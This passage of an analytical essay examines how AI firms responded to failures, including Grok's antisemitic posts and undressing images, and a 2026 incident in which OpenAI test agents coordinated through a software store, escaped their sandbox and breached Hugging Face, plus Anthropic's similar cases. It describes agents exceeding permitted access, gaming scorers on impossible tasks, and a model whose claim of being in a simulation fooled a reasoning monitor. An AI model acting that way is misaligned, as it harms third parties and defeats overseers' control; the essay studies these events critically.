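- **The underlying model.** On 12 July, Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quoted him as saying that the next foundation model should be much better. On this account, new instructions could hide the fault but not remove it.

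The explanations may all be partly true, since a bad instruction does more damage in a model that readily follows it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also pointed to an instruction xAI publicly added over the 4 July weekend that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders could distinguish between the explanations by giving the old instructions to the repaired model and seeing whether the antisemitism returned. They can read Grok's published prompts but can't inspect its training, so it remains unclear whether the July repair was cosmetic.

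xAI released Grok 4 one day after it paused the chatbot's replies. The company therefore didn't delay the launch for long, if at all, to investigate. That fits commercial pressure, but there are no inside accounts of the decision like those from OpenAI's staff.

### Sexualised images on X

Grok's next major failure came from a feature that largely did what users asked. In summer 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, 2026). By late December, people on X were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. At the peak in early January, Grok was undressing people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

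On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X two days later and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people in images. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the restrictions but continued its investigation.

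The restrictions left large gaps. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests in tests from 14 to 16 January, including 17 after the reporters had said they would use the images to humiliate the person. The first tests may have coincided with the introduction of the restrictions, but Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the problem continued.

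X had concentrated on what Grok posted publicly, while the reporters could still get the images in private chats. The restrictions made the abuse less visible, which had some value because a public post can humiliate someone in front of thousands of people. But they didn't fix the underlying problem, because Grok would still sexualise a photograph of someone who hadn't agreed to it.

The law left a similar gap. Ofcom said it could investigate the spread of images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, users can share them with one another on the service, or the chatbot searched the internet to make them. Britain's data protection regulator, which opened its own investigation on 3 February, could examine how xAI had developed Grok. The European Commission had opened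 another investigation on 26 January. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its case in October.

### What prompted the deeper repairs

| Repair | Type | Time after the fault or release | Main pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's conversation cap | Containment | 10 days | Users and press |
| Return to the March GPT-4o | Incomplete containment | 4 days | Users |
| GPT-5 | Partial root-cause repair | About 15 weeks | Users' reports, press and internal research |
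| Retirement of GPT-4o | Containment | Nearly 10 months | Lawsuits and press |
| Grok's prompt reviews | Root-cause attempt, too narrow | 2 days to announce | Users and press |
| Removal of Grok's old code | Unsettled | Less than a week | Users and press |
| Grok's image restrictions | Partly containment, mostly cosmetic | About 3 weeks | Press and regulators |

Companies responded fastest to pressure from users, but users also pushed them in the wrong direction. Users preferred HH in the trial, complained about it after the release, and later persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. People complain about flattery when it is absurd, as it was in April, but may value the milder kind that does more harm over several months.

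The Raine lawsuit gave OpenAI's lawyers and executives strong reasons to act, but it can't explain GPT-5, which came out earlier in August. Reports from users and a study with MIT had already drawn the company's attention to the problem. The study found that people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although it couldn't show that heavy use caused them. The lawsuits are a more plausible cause of the later safeguards and of GPT-4o's retirement. Lawyers for the families claimed credit for the retirement, while OpenAI cited low use and better replacements.

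Regulators probably had the clearest influence on Grok's image restrictions, which X announced two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Public outrage was also growing, so the timing doesn't prove that Ofcom caused them. But what X left unrepaired closely matched what Ofcom had no power to regulate. A company under pressure may repair only the part of a fault that a regulator can punish. What X had left out came to light only when reporters tested the private chatbot.

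## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: warnings, repairs and resumed tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company didn't realise what had happened for about a week. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI revealed that its staff had seen signs of similar behaviour in May, June and early July.

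The models ran as agents, using software tools and working for long periods without human help. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Their test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach a shared store of software packages.

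### What staff saw in May and June

Misuse of the store began with broken training tasks. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the store. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and by 26 May some were using the store to reach the internet.

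Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or explain what it did next. Willison, summarising a talk by OpenAI staff, wrote that the company began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This appears to be the model that later led the intrusion, and OpenAI trained it while the message board and the internet route were still open. A repair in late May would have been unusually valuable because it would have closed both before the training began.

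On 27 June a security monitor detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before.

Their advice makes more sense if they saw the scan as part of the test, since a hacking test is supposed to make models probe computers. But these agents were probing OpenAI's own network. They were also sharing information when each was supposed to work alone, so their scores no longer measured what a single agent could do, and stopping would have lost results that were already partly invalid.

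OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what stopping the hacking tests would have cost, but it can be compared with the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed the intrusion. If a day without the tests cost as much as a day of that pause, stopping them for a day on 27 June would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the pause by about 7 percentage points. Stopping one set of tests for a day would probably have cost much less than a day of the pause, so a smaller reduction would have been enough.

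### The July repair

The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the store late on 4 July. The outage prompted the investigation that uncovered the compromise, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

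A rebuilt store was running less than five and a half hours after staff opened a security incident. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed a credential that many agents had shared, blocked the known route to administrator control and limited the requests that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

This decision is the hardest to defend of all those made before the intrusion. Staff had seen only suspicious activity on 27 June, but by 5 July they had evidence that agents had taken over a company system. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, yet the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

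Taking the store offline on 5 July caused little disruption, because the store had already failed. Keeping the tests stopped after the rebuild would have been the first precaution to delay research substantially. It isn't publicly known who approved the restart or whether anyone argued for waiting.

The agents' first attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, so the repair probably blocked their old method. But just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, when the rebuilt store had been running for less than 47 hours, they reached the internet by another route.

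### From the break-in to disclosure

About 1,200 agents used a message board that appeared on 8 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had tasks that seemed impossible, and they hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

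Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests, which were still running.

On 19 July a monitor reported unusual activity at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials taken in its intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

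That disclosure was quick once OpenAI knew the facts. Internally, however, almost two months had passed since a team first saw the message board.

### Why closing known routes wasn't enough

OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the intrusion. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway, copied it and received a high score. The model thus learned that going beyond its permitted tools could earn a high score.

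Over part of one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. Their unauthorised communication didn't become much more common overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began when agents that had learned to cooperate through an approved tool started cooperating without it.

The tasks also encouraged the agents to cheat. Among ExploitGym's 898 tasks there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as any other to come up. OpenAI did not need to find any security flaws before it could remove such tasks or set them aside.

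This evidence doesn't prove that the rewards caused the intrusion. OpenAI searched its past records for behaviour it already knew about, and greater capability alone may make a model probe more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In tests, the model then tried to break out of its closed environment and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. The attacks were simulated, but the comparison supports OpenAI's explanation.

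The July repair closed the routes that responders knew about, but it left this learned tendency in place, and the new tests gave agents the chance to find other routes. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. That agent could then share the route with the rest on the message board.

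Closing the routes was still necessary, but it became a cosmetic fix when OpenAI treated it as enough to restart the same tests. Within two days, the fix failed the criterion about unseen variants, one of the three criteria for repairs described earlier.

### What changed in August

The measures OpenAI took after 20 July, and the plan it published in August, went much further than the repairs of 5 and 6 July.

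| | Early July | After 20 July and in the August plan |
|---|---|---|
| The software store | Rebuilt, with known routes blocked | Removed from the research environment involved |
| Flaws not yet found | Some limits on agents' requests | Several independent barriers and regular automated attacks to test them |
| Monitoring | Existing security alerts | Automated monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests |
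| The models' behaviour | No change | Training to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Restarting work | Hacking tests resumed within about two days | Each type of work reviewed separately, with some still stopped on 26 August |
| Decisions | Poorly defined for this kind of event | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |

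The August plan addresses the cause of the intrusion as well as its route. But OpenAI said several parts of the plan were still under way, including the rules for decisions and a tool for stopping tests across the company. In November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI work that is listed on its *Safety* page. This appears to be the promised tool for stopping tests.

OpenAI calculated that its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it wasn't an independent test, because the company had used what it knew about the incident to improve its methods for finding such behaviour. Staff had also received a correct alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The new 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts may therefore matter more than better detection, because it requires staff to justify continuing.

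A simpler measure, giving the agents the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers, might also have helped. In ExploitGym, this could reduce models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents in July, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it had told them what was off limits.

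### Later disclosures about OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's August account of the intrusion did not cover everything its agents had done online. On 4 September outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published its new disclosure rules and six incident reports on 16 September.

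By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' behaviour, and its review was continuing. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had also found that agents had sent training and test data to outside services, and that it was removing users' images from hosting sites. These transfers happened before OpenAI introduced the safeguards in its August plan, so they don't show that those safeguards failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the intrusion as the most severe case of this kind the company had found.

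The plan got a better test in September, when a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The barriers were still incomplete, but OpenAI stopped much more of its work than it had before.

### Did commercial pressure cause these decisions?

OpenAI's report does not attribute any of these decisions to commercial pressure. The model that led the intrusion wasn't intended for sale, so its tests weren't directly delaying a product launch. But safety measures clearly competed with research speed. When it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". This shows the trade-off OpenAI made in late July, but not whether the same trade-off influenced anyone on 27 June or 7 July.

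Poor communication is the explanation with the strongest direct evidence. The leaders handling the July compromise hadn't learned of the May sighting or the message board's significance. But it can't fully explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders had already identified the board and linked it to movement through the network.

Unclear authority may explain more of that decision. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that the earlier rules weren't clear enough. An on-call employee who isn't sure they have the authority to stop another team's experiment has a reason to let it run.

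Staff also seem to have treated the problem as a security fault when it was partly a fault in the models. Security engineers find and close holes, and in early July they did so quickly. Explaining why the models kept searching for holes required researchers who study model behaviour. OpenAI had treated the internal model that posted its results on GitHub as a problem with model behaviour, pausing access and building new tests, so it was capable of stopping work when it recognised such a problem. Treating the July problem as a security fault is probably the best explanation for the early restart on 7 July.

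Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, could make all these decisions look worse than they were. If on-call staff had investigated 100 similar alerts and 99 had been harmless, letting the run continue on 27 June might have been reasonable. OpenAI hasn't published the actual figures. It also gave differing judgements on the day it released its findings, writing in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the accompanying post that they "should have". Hindsight bias is a weaker defence of the restart, because staff already had evidence of a serious compromise.

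None of these explanations rules out pressure. A company in a hurry may fail to decide who can stop an experiment, and its staff may be more willing to believe that a quick repair is enough. Messages from 27 June and 5 to 7 July could show whether anyone mentioned a deadline, who asked for the restart and how staff had handled similar alerts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned remedies. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Those investigations may produce better evidence.

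### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

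| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly said it was in a simulation and continued |
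| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |

In all four cases, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but an environment built by an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Claude didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online, and it didn't coordinate with other agents. Anthropic's main failure was that neither it nor its partner had noticed the open connection, whereas OpenAI's staff saw warnings and judged them less serious than they were. Anthropic's immediate stop in July was more cautious than OpenAI's response on 27 June, but by then Anthropic knew what had just happened to OpenAI.

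On 30 July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its description of the incidents and reported results that undermined its optimism. It had rerun the models from different points in the original records, and the newest model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

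Researchers also changed the evidence given to Mythos 5. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The company said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly, so the hurry came at least partly from a desire to be open.

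Like the three earlier corrections to Anthropic's risk assessments, this one made Claude look worse, but this time Anthropic itself found and published the mistake.

Its findings also suggest a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's August plan relies on heavily. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would not have flagged the attack by Mythos 5, because the model claimed to be in a simulation and the system therefore concluded that no real harm was happening. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

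Anthropic's repair was incomplete in September. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, and its checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. It has since added tests based on the incidents, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

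Anthropic's account contains clearer evidence than OpenAI's that development outpaced safety checks. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents, but doesn't say whether competition set the pace of development.

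## Separate safety authority and protection for dissent inside the company

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it. Such rules help only if the people with the power to stop work can use it even when colleagues want to continue. The auditing experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that people making judgments tend to favour whoever they work for, even when they mean to be fair.

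### Five questions about a safety judge

How independent a safety judge is inside a company depends on five questions:

1. Who appoints the judge? An executive who wants a launch can pick someone who rarely objects.
2. Who pays the judge? Pay includes bonuses and shares, and the judge also needs a budget for tests.
3. Who can dismiss the judge? Someone whom the chief executive can remove has to weigh every objection against their job.
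4. What may the judge see? A judge who gets only a summary can't find what its writers left out.
5. Does silence mean stop or go? Some judges have to approve a release before it happens, while others have to object to prevent it.

Whether a judge's silence counts as approval or refusal matters most when the judge is busy. Suppose a company wants to release 20 models a year, its judge has time to examine 15, and one model in ten has a serious fault that an examination would reveal. If silence counts as approval, the company releases five unexamined models a year, including about one faulty model every two years. If silence counts as refusal, it releases no faulty models, but four or five sound ones have to wait each year. That rule also gives product teams a reason to answer the judge's questions quickly.

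### The judges at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and its nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

| | OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic's scaling officer | Anthropic's trust |
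|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Company leadership | The nonprofit's board | The company | The existing trustees |
| Financial position | Employees | Outside directors | Employee and shareholder | No shares |
| Who can dismiss | Company leadership | The nonprofit's board | The company | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |
| What they see | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports it asks for | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | What the company sends |
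| Silence means | Go | Go | Stop | Go |

The advisory group is the least independent of the four. Much of its evidence also comes from staff in one chain of command. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team among existing teams before an expected share sale. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Under either account, these staff are employed by the company that wants the release.

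The board committee is less directly involved in the launch, and it has used its power to seek delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, cited testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had often asked for more information before its final review. A request that managers accept is weaker evidence of independence than an order they resist, but this is the clearest public evidence that internal reviewers at either company have delayed a release.

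Anthropic's scaling officer approves important decisions together with the chief executive, so a release can't go ahead without the officer's approval. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its founders. As a founder, he is hard to push aside and understands the models well. But he also helps run the research he judges, and his shares in the company give him a financial interest in the decisions.

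The trustees, by contrast, own no shares and choose their own successors. But they have little involvement in daily decisions, and their main power is to elect directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Formal power can fail when somebody tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A law firm's review later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. But any OpenAI director considering a drastic step now knows that staff and investors may be able to reverse it.

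### NASA after the loss of Columbia

Other industries have been working for longer than the AI industry to make the people who judge safety independent. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not obtained them.

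The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme controlled its own budget, schedule and technical requirements, so the managers who could waive a requirement also benefited from the launch it would have delayed. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers, so a launch that did not meet a requirement could not go ahead without its approval. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies, a power that could have slowed the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan said preceded the Challenger accident.

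NASA created a separate safety authority under its chief engineer in 2005. Within about a year, it moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres. The engineers there worked closer to the projects they judged. But NASA funded them separately from those projects and gave dissenters a formal appeal up to the agency's head, and it has kept this basic arrangement since.

Its limits were clear in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" because more foam might come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued partly that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later, since NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station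 if the shuttle was damaged.

Discovery flew safely in July, although one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The separate authority didn't prevent the launch, but it put the objection on record under two officials' names and left one identifiable person responsible for overruling them.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings.

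The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own engineers carry out some of its safety checks. Under an older system, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work at Boeing, and they reported directly to the FAA. Under a scheme that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers, who dealt with the FAA. Boeing paid the engineers under both systems, but the change reduced the FAA's power over appointments and its direct contact with the engineers.

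A US House committee report from September 2020 described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the engineers who represented the FAA at the company reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2013, Boeing staff had discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An engineer representing the FAA agreed with this description. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it.

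Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Boeing also made poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and the FAA didn't fully understand the final version of MCAS.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of the engineers individually, protected their right to contact it directly and banned managers from interfering with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

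In 2019 the FAA also took back responsibility for issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It did not let Boeing issue them again until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks. OpenAI's advisory group resembles Boeing's unit before the reforms, except that no regulator with the FAA's powers oversees it.

### Why promises made in advance erode

A company can also try to protect safety by deciding what it will do before it is under pressure. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, for example, dates from a time when no model was close to the threshold.

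Such a promise costs little when the company makes it but a lot if the company has to pause. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of its models will cross a threshold next year, and that the resulting pause would cost $500 million. The expected cost of the promise is therefore $50 million. If the promise earns the company $80 million worth of extra trust from customers, staff and regulators, the company gains on average by making it.

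Suppose a model crosses the threshold. Keeping the promise would then cost the full $500 million. If breaking it would cost $200 million in lost trust, the company would save $300 million by breaking it, even if its leaders were sincere when they made the promise.

A company can usually avoid keeping a promise without openly breaking it, by interpreting a threshold narrowly, rewriting the policy or letting the promise lapse. OpenAI appears to have let one lapse. In July 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. The team responsible disbanded in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received that share.

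OpenAI partly followed its policy on Critical models in August 2026, when it slowed its work on Astra but didn't halt it. The company was also rewriting the policy that month, on the grounds that much of it dated from 2023, when the risks were theoretical. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own implied commitment to pause. Rules go out of date, so a rewrite isn't proof of bad faith. It would be more convincing if the company sometimes made its rules stricter when doing so put it at a disadvantage, or if changes took effect only after a delay and with the board committee's consent.

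Automatic rules are harder to erode because nobody has to choose to apply them. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, a run now stops if nobody responds, whereas the default on 27 June was to continue. A rule like this suits sudden alarms, but not decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release, which take weeks of judgement.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped or delayed some of their own work in the second half of 2026.

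| Company and period | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Smaller runs, other research and products |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | Sale of existing models |
| OpenAI, announced on 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of existing models |
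| Anthropic, at least six weeks, announced on 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped part of its AI development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion, although it had made them more urgent. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Altman still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI could therefore stop training without immediately losing sales.

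The company's September pause, which came after a research model reached the internet, was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause may have hurt the company less than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If some of the idle training computers could serve customers instead, the pause would have relieved that shortage.

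The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety staff have influence, because it delayed a product. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference and the White House meeting on AI safety. Caution was good publicity that week, but a company seeking only publicity could have launched a new model at the conference.

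In November, OpenAI turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to release. If the reviewers can withhold approval, these reviews could prevent a model from advancing until they explicitly approve it. The company had relied more on judgement at these two points.

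Anthropic's delay differed from the first two pauses because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it had also moved more than 100 technical staff from building frontier models to safety work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Going public evidently hadn't made a delay impossible, since Anthropic announced this one 11 days after its shares began trading, in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called the largest initial public offering on record.

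As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI.

Forecasters disagree with Anthropic about how much time these steps gain. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland reported that the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI was speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

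Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result isn't independent confirmation. During the wait, they explained, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the promise hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of Claude, he reasoned, the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

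These estimates measure the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve security and alignment before training, and six weeks of work by 100 extra people could help with that even if the date hardly moves. It will be easier to judge whether the work helped if Anthropic publishes what it fixed.

In all four cases, executives who could have continued chose to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, wanted predictable and verifiable rules instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection still applied in December, because leaders who can pause at their own discretion can also decide when to resume.

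### What staff can achieve by speaking or leaving

Employees often know about a problem before any committee does, and they can put pressure on a company by leaving it. Amodei wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition for talented staff can therefore push companies towards safety, even when they are under pressure to move quickly to win customers.

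Resignations can weaken dissent inside a company, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have objected. If 10 of 40 safety researchers would oppose a launch and five of them resign, the share of opponents falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its chief futurist, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams.

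Employees who speak out are safer in a group. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) eventually had 1,386 signatories from frontier companies, far too many to fire. But some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and it asked for government action, so signing didn't require anyone to oppose their employer.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In October he explained his reasons in The Atlantic, and he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

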